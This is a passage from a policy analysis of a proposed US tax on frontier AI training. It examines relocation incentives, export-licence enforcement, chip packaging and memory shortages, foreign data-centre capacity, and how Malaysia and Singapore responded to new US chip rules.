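In the earlier example, a developer facing a 20% training tax would gain about $125 million per run by moving, before accounting for any delay. A charge of $125 million per run would remove that gain. But Trump spoke of taxing companies that build, which suggests a single payment for each site. If a site for the reference run costs $8 billion, at about $35 billion a gigawatt with chips included, and the developer uses it for 14 such runs over four years, it would save about $1.75 billion. A one-off charge of about 22% of the site's cost would cancel that saving. If Congress taxed only the building and its power supply, and these made up a quarter of the cost, the rate would need to be close to 90%.

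Even at a high rate, a tax on new construction would leave two gaps. A developer could rent from a Norwegian or Japanese company instead of building, and the tax would not apply to sites that American companies already own abroad. Taxing American developers' training worldwide, at the same rate as at home, would close both gaps.

A charge on foreign data centres would also apply to many that have nothing to do with training. Deutscher notes that cloud companies run ordinary business computing and AI chips in the same buildings, some of which are older than today's language models. In Bragg's article, her colleague Ina Fried adds that companies often need foreign sites for reliability, fast responses to nearby users, or because local law requires them to process data there.

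Local opposition is making it harder to build data centres in the United States. Bragg cites Ballotpedia, which counted 53 ballot measures on data centres in 13 states up to November 2026. Voters favoured limits in 52 of them. If a developer can get a site approved sooner in Finland than in Ohio, moving abroad saves time, and the charge would have to be higher to keep the developer at home.

### Could export licences enforce a training tax?

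A president who wanted to charge companies without asking Congress might turn to export licences. The H20 agreement of August 2025, which exchanged licences for a share of Nvidia's revenue, is a precedent. BIS could in theory refuse to license chips for a foreign site until the developer had paid a training tax on the work it planned to do there.

BIS gets most of its power from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act lets it control exports for national security and foreign policy reasons, and does not list raising revenue as a purpose. The security test concerns goods that would add significantly to another country's military potential and so harm the United States. A developer's own chips in a guarded building in Canada would be very unlikely to meet that test. The act also makes American technological leadership a security interest that BIS has to weigh when it writes controls,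 and developers would certainly argue that a tax harms that leadership.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) cites a broader power to take any other action necessary to carry out the act. That power does not cover actions that another law forbids, and the act itself forbids BIS to charge a fee for handling a licence application. The government might call a payment a licence condition rather than a fee, but a court could well treat them as the same.

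A further limit is the Constitution's ban on taxing goods exported from any state, which the Supreme Court applies strictly. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corporation* (1998), it struck down a harbour charge of 0.125% of the value of exported cargo. The government had called the charge a fee for using the ports, but the Court held that it was a tax because the amount depended on the cargo's value and did not match the services the exporter used. A charge set as a share of the price of chips leaving Texas would probably fail for the same reason.

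The Constitution's ban on taxing exports probably does not protect foreign training from tax. A training tax would apply to computing done after the chips arrived, and Congress already taxes American companies on business they do abroad. The ban may not cover most new chips, since a chip shipped directly from Taiwan to Norway is not exported from an American state. BIS would still need Congress's permission to charge for such a shipment.

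These limits may be weaker in practice. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from the usual duty to consult the public before it makes a rule. In November BIS used this exemption to extend the suspension of its restrictions on affiliates of blacklisted companies until 10 January 2027. The act also blocks the usual route for challenging an agency's decisions in court, though companies can still bring constitutional claims. A developer waiting for 116,000 chips also has good reason not to sue BIS, which licenses them.

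Congress could remove most of the legal doubt by passing a worldwide training tax and giving BIS a role in enforcing it. BIS can already withdraw export privileges from people convicted of certain crimes, such as espionage and smuggling, and Congress could add evasion of the training tax to the list. Congress could also let tax inspectors use the reports that exporters file under the November exclusion. Those reports could help inspectors find American-owned chips in the five countries, but inspectors would still need the developer's records to work out how much training it had done on them.

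The best argument for using export controls this way is that a developer can't train without chips. It can hide a foreign training run from tax inspectors more easily than it can buy 116,000 chips without a supplier noticing. It also needs new chips every few years, so BIS would have regular chances to stop a company that hadn't paid the tax. And if the tax is meant to reduce catastrophic risk, it has a security purpose. BIS could cite its finding in the AI Diffusion Rule that sending the most advanced models, or the means to make them, abroad raises the risk of theft, even in allied countries.

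But BIS should refuse a licence if chips in the destination country would threaten American security, however much the developer offers to pay. If there is no such threat, the act gives BIS little basis for refusing. Licences that bring in money also give the government a reason to approve sales it should refuse, which was a common objection to the H20 agreement. Allied governments might cooperate less too. Japan and the Netherlands restrict exports of chipmaking machines partly because Washington has persuaded them that security is at stake, and Washington would find that harder to argue if its licences also protected American tax revenue.

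BIS can withhold a licence only where it requires one, and an American developer needs none in the open countries or in the five that the November exclusion covers. To enforce a training tax through licences, BIS would first have to bring back a worldwide licence requirement like the one it repealed in November.

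## Do packaging and memory shortages keep training in place?

Shortages of advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limit the number of AI chips made each year, but they do little to keep those chips in any one country. A company with chips on order can usually have them delivered to Norway instead of Texas. A company without an order faces a long wait, as does one that wants a second cluster abroad within months while keeping its first running at home. The shortages therefore hinder new rivals and developers moving in a hurry more than established developers that plan ahead.

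### From silicon wafer to server

A Blackwell chip starts as a silicon wafer 30 centimetres across. TSMC prints the processor circuits on it, which takes about three months, then tests the wafer and cuts it into dozens of processors, called dies. Each Blackwell chip uses two dies.

Meanwhile, a memory company makes the HBM by stacking eight or twelve thin memory dies and connecting them with thousands of tiny vertical wires. A Blackwell chip has eight of these stacks.

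Advanced packaging joins the processors and memory. TSMC's main version is CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). The company sets the processor dies and HBM stacks side by side on a thin layer with much finer wiring than a circuit board, then mounts the unit on a base that connects it to the rest of the server. A failure at this stage is expensive because TSMC has to throw away the processors and memory along with the package.

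After more tests, the chips go to server makers such as Foxconn and Quanta, which fit them into racks with networking and cooling equipment. One common Nvidia rack holds 72 Blackwell chips. The server makers ship the racks to data centres from factories in Taiwan, Mexico, the United States and elsewhere.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components assumes that TSMC finishes the processor wafer about ten weeks before the chip is sold and starts packaging about eight weeks before. Including time in the wafer and server factories, a new order takes roughly half a year to arrive, even for a buyer at the front of the queue.

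Packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), not processor wafers, limited how many AI chips companies could make in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used about 87% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity and 90% of the world's HBM by value that year, but only about 10% of TSMC's advanced processor wafers. If these four had needed more wafers, they could have outbid phone makers for them, but other buyers had little packaging capacity or HBM to give up.

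During 2025, the tighter limit shifted from packaging to memory. The four companies used 99% of CoWoS capacity in the first quarter but 84% in the last, after TSMC added new lines, while their share of HBM rose to 97% over the year. Processor wafers have since become scarce too. Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, reported in September that TSMC's two most advanced processes were in short supply along with its packaging.

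### Packaging capacity and who has booked it

TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity, so all the figures come from analysts and suppliers. Capacity is measured in wafers packaged per month, and each wafer carries several finished chips. In June, the market research firm TrendForce (2026) relayed an estimate of 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month for 2026. The industry reportedly expects at least 200,000 a month in 2027 (Chen, 2026), and *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (AsiaAI.FYI, 2026) gives the company's plan for 2028.

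| Date | TSMC's CoWoS capacity (wafers a month) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | Epoch AI |
| End of 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | Epoch AI |
| End of 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | Epoch AI |
| 2026 | 120,000–140,000 | TrendForce |
| 2027 | at least 200,000 | Chen |
| 2028 | 260,000 | AsiaAI.FYI |

Epoch AI uses a lower figure for the end of 2026, 90,000 to 110,000 wafers. The higher figure fits better with Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* (2026), which puts CoWoS growth at 80% a year through 2027. At that rate, 70,000 wafers at the end of 2025 would grow to 126,000 a year later.

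Packaging capacity is growing very fast by the standards of heavy industry, but demand still exceeds it. In June, TrendForce estimated the gap between supply and demand at about 20% and expected it to halve by the end of the year. *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026) reports that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, called capacity "extremely tight" in July. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* reports that in October TSMC was considering a price rise of up to 20%, though TSMC had not confirmed it. TSMC would probably not try to raise prices if it expected supply to match demand within weeks.

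Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands*, reported in May that almost every package TSMC makes is already usable, so growth has to come from new lines. These need clean rooms and specialised machines, and the machines take seven to nine months to arrive. To save time on construction, TSMC converted a former LCD factory. Borecraft expects the site to pass 40,000 wafers a month by late 2026, which would be almost a third of the company's total.

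TSMC does nearly all of this work in Taiwan. It also makes processor wafers in Arizona but still has to send some of them to Taiwan for packaging, and AsiaAI.FYI says it is an open question what share TSMC can package in the United States. Other companies take some of the overflow. *Foundry 2.0* (Zeng, 2026) names the Taiwanese firm ASE as a main beneficiary, and AsiaAI.FYI adds Amkor and UMC. TrendForce expected such partners to add capacity for 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, bringing the industry total close to 200,000 a month.

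Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, the largest buyer, used about 59% of CoWoS capacity in 2025, against 13% for Google and 9% for AMD. For 2026, Nvidia booked 800,000 to 850,000 wafers, more than half of TSMC's output, according to Zuhair's *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC’s Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead*. *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026) reports that Morgan Stanley expects AMD's share to rise and Nvidia's to fall in 2027.

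### High-bandwidth memory

Outside China, only three companies make HBM: SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and the American company Micron, which makes most of its memory in Taiwan and Japan. *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives their shares of revenue. The second-quarter figures come from Counterpoint Research, according to *Samsung strengthens its position in the HBM market in Q2 2026* (Shaik, 2026). They add up to 101% because of rounding.

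| Company | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SK hynix | 58% | 50% |
| Samsung | 21% | 33% |
| Micron | 21% | 18% |

Samsung may since have taken the lead. The research firm Bernstein estimates that Samsung passed SK hynix in HBM revenue in the third quarter, according to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*.

HBM production is harder to expand than ordinary memory production. HBM takes roughly three times as much wafer area per gigabyte, so a factory that switches to it produces far less memory. Stacking adds losses, because one bad layer can ruin a stack. If each layer had a 99% chance of working, 92% of eight-layer stacks would work but only 89% of twelve-layer ones. According to an account of SK hynix's October investor call (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*), the company said that more factories would not bring a matching increase in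 supply. It said products like HBM need more production steps, and finer circuits no longer add as much memory per wafer as they used to.

On the same call, SK hynix said that its HBM and ordinary memory were effectively sold out through 2029, and that customers were asking for more than twice what it could supply. It forecast that the shortage would last until 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). However, its long-term agreements with 14 customers, including the largest cloud companies, cover somewhat more than half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028. The rest depends on purchases still under negotiation.

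Memory companies have an interest in telling customers that supplies are running out, but SK hynix's profits also point to a shortage. The company reported an operating margin of 80% on quarterly revenue of more than 100 trillion won, about $75 billion (Hsiao, 2026, *SK Hynix's record quarter*). Memory used to have thin margins and regular gluts, and buyers would not pay five times a product's cost if they could get it for less elsewhere.

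SK hynix's M15X memory factory in Cheongju should reach full capacity at the end of 2026, and its first factory in Yongin should begin adding output in 2027. The company is building the shells of further factories early, but plans to open the clean rooms in stages and install machines only as demand requires. Past gluts have made it cautious, which may prolong the shortage.

Some buyers are also moving from twelve-layer HBM stacks to eight-layer ones, which lets them build more chips with less memory on each. The number of AI chips can therefore grow somewhat faster than the supply of HBM.

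### How much of the supply the reference run needs

The reference run's 116,000 Blackwell-class chips are a small part of a year's production. The table's figures rest on assumptions of eight 24-gigabyte HBM stacks per chip, fifteen chips per CoWoS wafer and a 98% success rate in packaging.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Chips | 116,000 |
| HBM stacks | about 930,000 |
| Memory in those stacks | about 22 million gigabytes |
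| World HBM output in 2025 ($35 billion, at an assumed $14 a gigabyte) | about 2.5 billion gigabytes |
| Share of 2025 HBM output | about 0.9% |
| CoWoS wafers | about 7,900 |
| TSMC's CoWoS output in 2026 (an average of 100,000 wafers a month) | about 1.2 million wafers |
| Share of 2026 CoWoS output | about 0.7% |

TSMC could package all the chips for the run in less than three days. The chips would use about 1% of the wafers that Nvidia booked for 2026. The newer version of Blackwell has 36 gigabytes in each memory stack, which raises the run's share of 2025 HBM output to about 1.3%, but HBM output has grown since then.

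An order of this size would not strain the supply chain, wherever the buyer put the chips, but orders for later runs will strain it more. The computing used in the largest runs grows about fivefold a year, while the computing power of all the chips sold in a quarter grows about 2.5-fold. The share of world output needed for one frontier run therefore doubles every year, and could be around 3% by the end of 2028. A developer that wanted that many chips at once would have to arrange the order years ahead.

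### Changing the delivery address

Packaging and memory shortages limit how many chips factories can make, but buyers decide where to use them. A developer that plans its next training run in Norway needs no more processors, HBM or packaging than it would have needed at home.

Most of these chips come from outside the taxing country. A chip bound for Texas was usually packaged in Taiwan and contains memory from South Korea. Supply contracts determine who gets the chips but, as far as anyone has reported, do not tie the chips to a country. To keep chips at home, the United States would need an explicit rule, such as the 50% limit in the AI Diffusion Rule.

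Price rises do not favour the home country either. Packaging one Blackwell-class chip costs about $1,100, based on Epoch AI's figure of $17,000 for a wafer of the type Blackwell uses. A 20% rise in packaging prices would add about $26 million to the cost of the 116,000 chips, on a site that costs about $8 billion. The developer would pay that increase whether it built in Ohio or Finland. Memory prices are rising faster, but they are also the same for both sites.

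The company that can change where chips are delivered is often not the developer that trains on them. Nvidia reserves the packaging capacity, cloud companies order chips from Nvidia, and many developers rent computing power from the cloud companies. Several large cloud companies could easily put chips abroad because they run data centres in dozens of countries. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

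Google has even more freedom because it designs its own chips (TPUs). Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Broadcom, Google's partner in making them, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026. Together they had the computing power of two million Nvidia H100s, an older chip that Epoch AI uses as a unit. The reference run needs the equivalent of about 290,000 H100s, or about two weeks of TPU shipments. Google uses many of these chips to serve customers and sells or rents others, but it would have to divert only a modest part of one quarter's deliveries.

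A buyer needs a building ready when the chips arrive. A chipmaker with a long queue of customers has little reason to hold an order, and the buyer does not want expensive chips sitting in a warehouse. For a developer that already has an order, preparing a site abroad is therefore likely to be a bigger obstacle than the shortage.

### How quickly new chips could change the map

The world's stock of AI chips is very young. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. In 2023, it grew roughly sixfold a year. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, whose sales the data did not yet include.

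If sales double every nine months, the chips sold in the last nine months have as much computing power as all the chips sold before them. For example, if sales in the last nine months were 100, they were 50 in the nine months before, and 25, 12.5 and so on in the periods before that. These earlier sales add up to 100.

If world capacity doubled steadily every nine months, chips less than a year old would provide 60% of it. Epoch AI's data on the total stock fit this well. Capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, so chips less than a year old provided about 62%.

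If the trend continues, companies will install as much computing power in the next nine months as exists now, and they will have to choose where to put it. Suppose the taxing country has 70% of the world's capacity and would normally receive 70% of new chips. If a tax lowers its share of new chips to 50% and no existing chips move, its share of world capacity falls to 60% after nine months and 55% after eighteen.

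This does not depend much on whether growth continues. If sales stayed at today's level, the industry would still sell as much computing power in about thirteen months as it has sold in its whole history.

The stock of chips turns over even faster for the developers most likely to pay a frontier training tax. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. Anthropic's is probably growing faster. At fourfold growth, three quarters of the computing power a developer has at the end of a year was added during that year. If the developer left its existing chips in place and put only new ones abroad, most of its computing power would be outside the tax within a year.

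These figures count all AI chips, and companies use many of them to serve customers or run recommendation systems. That makes training easier to move, because a developer can keep serving customers with its chips at home and train on the new ones abroad.

The calculation shows how fast the geographic distribution of chips could change if buyers were free to choose any site. In the first nine months they mostly aren't, because the chips due for delivery by next summer already have buildings set aside for them, and those buildings and their power connections are paid for.

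### Power and buildings

A data centre large enough for the reference run commonly takes one to three years to build. The power connection can take longer, because the local utility may have to add a substation or new lines, and the makers of large transformers and gas turbines have years-long backlogs. A chip order, by contrast, takes about half a year plus the time in the queue.

Some companies have built much faster. The AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, says it had the first 100,000 chips at its Colossus 1 site in Memphis running 122 days after it started work. It took over an empty factory and brought in gas turbines on trailers, so it didn't have to build the shell or, at first, the full grid connection. A developer could look for a disused factory or aluminium smelter abroad, but few have enough power, and not every country would let it run gas turbines while it waits for the grid.

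Colossus 1 would also have been too small, because its first 100,000 H100s had about a third of the computing power the reference run needs. According to Epoch AI, the largest AI data centre in the world reached 200,000 H100-equivalents in February 2025 and 300,000 in June. No single site could therefore have done the reference run in 100 days until mid-2025. The computing power of the largest site has been doubling every seven months since 2024, so sites of this size are no longer exceptional, though most of the largest are in the United States.

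Today's packaging and memory shortages hardly affect a developer that plans to move training abroad, because a foreign site started now won't need chips until 2028. TSMC intends to have twice its present packaging capacity by then. The developer does need to secure supplies for 2028, and buyers are already signing contracts for that year's memory, but it would need to do the same for a site at home.

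A developer could move within a year by taking over an existing site from another company or persuading its cloud provider to swap customers between two data centres. For example, the provider might move some of its ordinary AI customers from Sweden to Virginia and give the Swedish site to the developer. This swap needs no new chips or buildings, but it works only if the provider has enough chips of the same kind in one place and the customers who move don't need their data to stay in Europe.

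### Moving chips that are already installed

A developer could also ship its existing chips to the new site. At 72 chips to a rack, the chips for the reference run fill about 1,600 racks, each weighing around 1.4 tonnes. Moving the total of about 2,200 tonnes would take about twenty flights by a large cargo aircraft. At an assumed $10 a kilogram, the freight would cost about $22 million, much less than the $125 million that the developer in the earlier example saves on each run by avoiding a 20% tax.

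The lost time costs far more. Technicians have to drain the cooling system, disconnect thousands of cables and pack the racks, then reverse those steps abroad and find the chips and cables that failed on the way. At $3 a chip-hour, the idle chips cost about $8.4 million a day. If the move takes two months, the developer loses about $500 million and needs four tax-free runs to earn it back. It would also need an equally large building abroad while its old one stood empty.

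Scarcity makes this worse. The developer could normally rent other chips for two months, but spare clusters of 116,000 chips are hard to find when HBM and packaging are short, so its next model is likely to be late. At $500 million a month in lost business, the delay would cost another $1 billion, and the move would take about a dozen training runs to pay off. Chips that are already a year or two old might not remain suitable for frontier training that long.

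But a shortage also helps relocation in one respect, by making it cheaper for a developer to leave its home site and train abroad on new chips. The developer doesn't need to move its old chips, since it can use them at home to serve customers or rent them out at a high price. If chips were plentiful, a cluster left at home would lose much of its value.

A developer might want a complete second cluster abroad as a reserve, so that it could threaten to leave or switch countries when tax rates changed. While chips are short, the developer would have to fill that cluster from its own orders, with chips that could otherwise be earning money elsewhere. Keeping the cluster idle would cost about $350 million per 1,000 hours, and few companies would pay that for the option of avoiding a tax.

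### Newcomers and rivals

The shortage is a much greater obstacle for a company without an allocation. An untaxed developer in France or Japan that wants to use the tax to catch up with American competitors would have to buy chips from Nvidia, whose largest customers order years ahead, or design its own and ask TSMC for packaging capacity. It might get the packaging from ASE, Amkor or Intel instead, but it would still need HBM.

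Newcomers also pay more for memory. Long-term contracts cap prices on about half of all purchases of DRAM, the memory used to make HBM, according to *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (박, 2026). TrendForce expects average contract prices, including HBM, to rise 15% to 20% in the last quarter of 2026. Buyers without a long-term contract have no such cap, and SK hynix asks for deposits and similar guarantees from those who want one.

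Developers may still be able to get around the shortages by using older chips, which are easier to get than new ones. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, probably intended for Chinese customers. About 293,000 H200s can do the reference run in 100 days, so that stock was enough for two runs at once. Nvidia may have sold many of them since, but the case shows that chips meant for one country can become available to others when export rules or demand change.

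A rival could also rent chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2026, about fifty times what the reference run needs. Epoch AI notes that much of this capacity is not owned or used by the leading AI developers. But it is spread over many sites and owners, and a frontier run needs a large block of chips in one place. Epoch AI also expects OpenAI and Anthropic to take up more of the world's capacity in the next few years, which would leave less for others to rent.

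The tax could also help rivals get chips by freeing those that a taxed developer no longer wants. If the developer cancels an order for 10,000 chips because of the tax, another buyer takes them almost at once, since demand for memory is more than twice the supply. The world total therefore stays the same.

Whether this causes leakage depends on who buys the chips and how they use them. A Japanese developer that trains models on the chips adds to training abroad, but an American cloud company that uses them to answer customers' questions does not. Leakage through this channel is the share of cancelled chips that end up training models abroad, so if one in ten does, leakage is 10%. When chips are plentiful, a cancelled order does not help a rival much, because it can already buy as many as it wants. A shortage slows rivals down in general, but makes them more likely to gain from a tax on another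 developer, because the cancelled order frees up chips they could not otherwise get.

This effect should weaken after a few years. SK hynix plans to install machines in its new factories according to demand, and TSMC presumably does much the same. If the tax lowered the orders they expected, they would add less capacity, and some of the chips that the taxed developer gave up would never be made.

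## Could allied and Southeast Asian countries take relocated training?

Allied and Southeast Asian countries could take a large amount of relocated training from about 2028, but very few have room for a frontier run today. Outside the United States, China and the Gulf, most sites with the 230 megawatts the reference run needs are still planned or under construction, and other companies have already booked many of them.

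### What exists now

The United States had about 75% of the world's high-performance AI computing in 2025 and the European Union less than 5%, according to *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). Five per cent of the world's chips at the start of 2026 would be enough for two or three reference runs at once, but the EU's chips are spread over many sites. Europe's major known AI data centres together have less computing power than the single site Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Australia and South Korea had no publicly known large concentrations of AI chips in operation.

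Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that New Carlisle's computing equipment can draw about 1,037 megawatts. That is enough for at least four reference runs. Most of the sites Epoch AI tracks are American, even though it uses a lower size threshold for foreign ones. Its coverage is incomplete, but Epoch AI would probably not miss a foreign site as large as New Carlisle.

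In 2025, companies announced several foreign sites that could hold all or much of the reference run. The table is based on an assumed 2 kilowatts per chip, which is consistent with OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, where about 100,000 chips use just over 200 megawatts.

| Site | Planned power (megawatts) | Main companies | Time for the reference run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fouju, France | 1,400 | MGX, Mistral, Nvidia | 16 days |
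| Visakhapatnam, India | about 1,000 | Google | 23 days |
| Narvik, Norway | 230 at first | Nscale, Aker | 100 days |
| Sakai, Japan | 150 at first | SoftBank | 153 days |
| Ulsan, South Korea | about 100 | SK, Amazon | 230 days |
| Loughton, United Kingdom | up to 90 | Nscale, Microsoft | 256 days |

These times assume that one developer gets the whole site, which is unlikely. Narvik has almost exactly the right amount of power, but Microsoft signed a $6.2 billion contract for computing there in September 2025. A developer could use Narvik only if Microsoft rented it the chips. Fouju is more likely to help a rival expand, because the French developer Mistral is one of the partners. Fouju's first phase is not due until 2028.

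Few large sites have spare capacity, because their owners usually find a main customer before they build. A policy brief by the European think tank interface notes that this customer is often a frontier AI company, and that Europe has too few of these companies to fill the sites the EU wants. In June 2025, the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in its "AI gigafactories", but Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that nobody had started building one a year later. An American developer trying to avoid a tax at home would be the kind of customer these projects lack, so a training tax could get some of them built.

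### Delays and electricity prices

Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the value of a 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries. The biggest difference between countries was the time from project approval to the first running chips:

| Country | Months from approval to first operation |
|---|---|
| United States | 24 |
| Canada, Finland, France, India, Australia | roughly 24–36 |
| United Kingdom | 34 |
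| South Korea | 40 |
| Germany | 42 |

The times exclude the site search, early permits, and the year or so it takes to reach full capacity. They also vary a lot within each country. A grid connection takes about three years in Scotland but can take five or more in the rest of Britain. In India, the American company Colt took six years from buying land in Mumbai to opening a 100-megawatt site.

In the model, a one-year delay costs an American site $543 million over its lifetime, more than doubling its electricity price would. A training tax could cost more than that. A 100-megawatt site holds about 50,000 chips, which would do about $1.3 billion of training a year at $3 a chip-hour. A 20% tax would cost about $260 million a year, so avoiding it for a little over two years would make up for the delay. Germany is eighteen months slower than the United States, and that delay costs $877 million,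 or more than three years of tax. These figures don't include the extra losses of a developer that has no other chips and so finishes its next model late.

In the model, Finland, Canada and India rank next after the United States as the best places to build outside the Gulf. If American projects took a year longer, all three would overtake it. Voters and local governments are already making American projects harder to approve, so these countries could become more attractive even without a tax.

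Canada is probably the easiest place for an American developer to move training to, but its provinces ration power. Alberta's grid operator has limited new connections for large users to 1,200 megawatts in total through 2028, enough for about five reference runs if every megawatt went to training. British Columbia plans to offer AI projects 300 megawatts every two years. A developer can avoid the queue for grid power by bringing its own gas turbines, which Alberta encourages.

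Electricity prices matter less than delays, except where power is very expensive. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that American AI data centres pay about 7.5 cents a kilowatt-hour. At that price, electricity for the reference run would cost about $42 million, and each extra cent would add $5.6 million. Large users in Quebec and northern Norway often pay 5 cents or less, which would save about $14 million. South Korean industry pays roughly 13 cents, which would add about $31 million. British industry has recently paid around 25 cents, among the highest prices in the developed world. That would add about $98 million, more than half of the $165 million a developer would save by avoiding a 20% tax.

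### Splitting a run across sites

A developer that can't find 230 megawatts in one place could split the run between two or three smaller sites. Sakai and Ulsan, for example, are about 600 kilometres apart and would together have 250 megawatts.

A developer can split a training run between sites by keeping a full copy of the model at each site and training each copy on different data. After every step, the sites exchange the changes they have calculated, average them and apply the result to all the copies. If the model has two trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and each takes up two bytes, each site has to send about 4 terabytes per step. If a step takes 20 seconds, the link must carry 1.6 trillion bits a second. That is far more than an ordinary internet connection can carry, but less than a tenth of the capacity of a single pair of modern optical fibres. The distance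 hardly matters, because a signal takes only about 6 milliseconds to travel from Sakai to Ulsan and back.

Chips that share one copy of the model have to exchange data many times within each training step, so they must be close together. But one copy may fit on a few hundred chips, so a fairly small site can still take part. Google trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centres in 2023, and Microsoft has linked its large sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta so they can train a model together.

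In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers also published DiLoCo, a method in which the sites exchange updates only about once every 500 steps. This cuts traffic about 500-fold, so an ordinary leased line might be enough. But they tested it on small models, and nobody has publicly shown that it works for a run of 10^27 operations.

Every additional site also makes interruptions more likely, because a failure at one can delay all the others. If each site works 98% of the time, two sites are both working 96% of the time, and five are all working 90%. Two or three sites are therefore much more practical than ten.

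A developer can also avoid part of the tax by moving only part of a training run abroad. If 30% of the operations take place in Canada and the rest in Ohio, a US tax on domestic operations applies only to the 70% in Ohio.

### Data centres built for running models

Many foreign data centres run finished models or ordinary cloud services, and most of those could not host the main part of a frontier training run. Their owners may have divided the chips among many halls or customers. Older halls typically supply each rack with 10 or 20 kilowatts and cool it with air, while a rack of 72 Blackwell chips needs over 100 kilowatts and liquid cooling. Even a modern site may lack the fast network that training needs between thousands of chips.

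Singapore, for example, has little room for relocated training. Its data centres have more than 1,400 megawatts of capacity, but they are mostly ordinary cloud sites, and the government strictly rations new ones because the country has little land or clean power. In 2024, it set out plans for at least 300 megawatts of extra capacity. One reference run would use about three quarters of those 300 megawatts.

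These sites are more useful for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores. Producing the attempts can take most of the computing at this stage, and it is the same kind of work as answering customers' queries. Separate sites can produce attempts and send them to a central cluster, which updates the model. As developers spend more on this stage, they can move more of their training to sites that could not host a whole run. A tax that covered only the central cluster would miss this computing even if it stayed in the taxing country.

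### Malaysia after the November rule

Malaysia has the largest data-centre boom in Southeast Asia, but official figures make it look larger than it is. In early November, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, put the combined maximum demand of the country's 117 data centres at about 23,500 megawatts (Mustaffa, 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*). That is more than Peninsular Malaysia's peak electricity demand in 2024, about 20,000 megawatts. The figure must therefore include many sites that are not yet running, and AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) describes the 117 as approved projects. Many of them also serve ordinary cloud customers such as social media and shopping companies.

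Much of this planned capacity depended on Chinese customers. A former project manager in Shanghai told Mustaffa that operators had contracted for large amounts of electricity and reserved half of it for Chinese clients. He thought up to half of the capacity signed for in Southeast Asia might never be built because of the new rules. He is a single unnamed source, but lenders were worried even before the rules came out. Teoh (2026) reported on 13 November, in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, that according to bankers, about half of the financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centres had stalled.

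The November rule could make Malaysia more useful to a taxed American developer. American companies need no licence to bring their own chips there, and some operators now have land and power contracts but no customers who can lawfully get the chips. Taking over a half-built site with a grid connection could save the developer a year or more.

President Trump's threat to tax American data centres abroad could bring training back to the United States. The Malaysian firm Kenanga Research estimates that American cloud companies could move about 36% of their overseas capacity home, which would affect about 10% of Malaysia's planned data centres, according to Xinhua's *Data center projects in Malaysia likely affected by U.S. reshoring* (2026). The rest would have to stay abroad, partly because the United States is short of power. Training is easier to move than most other data-centre work, so a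 larger share of it would probably move home.

### How Southeast Asian governments responded

Malaysia's government has told data centres to comply with the US rule while it tries to negotiate. Johari asked Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and whether operators can serve third parties. After the United States blacklisted the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed and six related firms on 24 November, operators were told, on his ministry's instructions, not to host or serve them.

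On 1 December, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said Malaysia would accept US conditions on American companies but not similar limits on companies from China or elsewhere. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) presents this as a response to the export rule, but Anwar was mostly talking about chips made in Malaysia, not Nvidia chips imported there. Five days later, he told two ministers to find out how the restrictions would affect chipmakers and said a common position among Southeast Asian countries would strengthen their case, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026).

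Singapore's response was more conciliatory. According to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026), two ministries said they did not condone companies using Singapore to evade other countries' export controls, and were talking with US officials about "trusted access" for Singapore companies. If the US agreed, a Singaporean cloud company might be able to get chips more easily and rent them to an American developer.

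Ang (2026) reports in *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* that Thailand's vice minister for commerce promised closer checks on data centres and that Indonesia asked companies how the rule would affect them. None of the four governments has threatened to keep American developers out, and none has much reason to. Americans were Malaysia's largest foreign investors in the first nine months of 2026, for example, investing about 60 billion ringgit ($14 billion).

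### Security risks of training abroad

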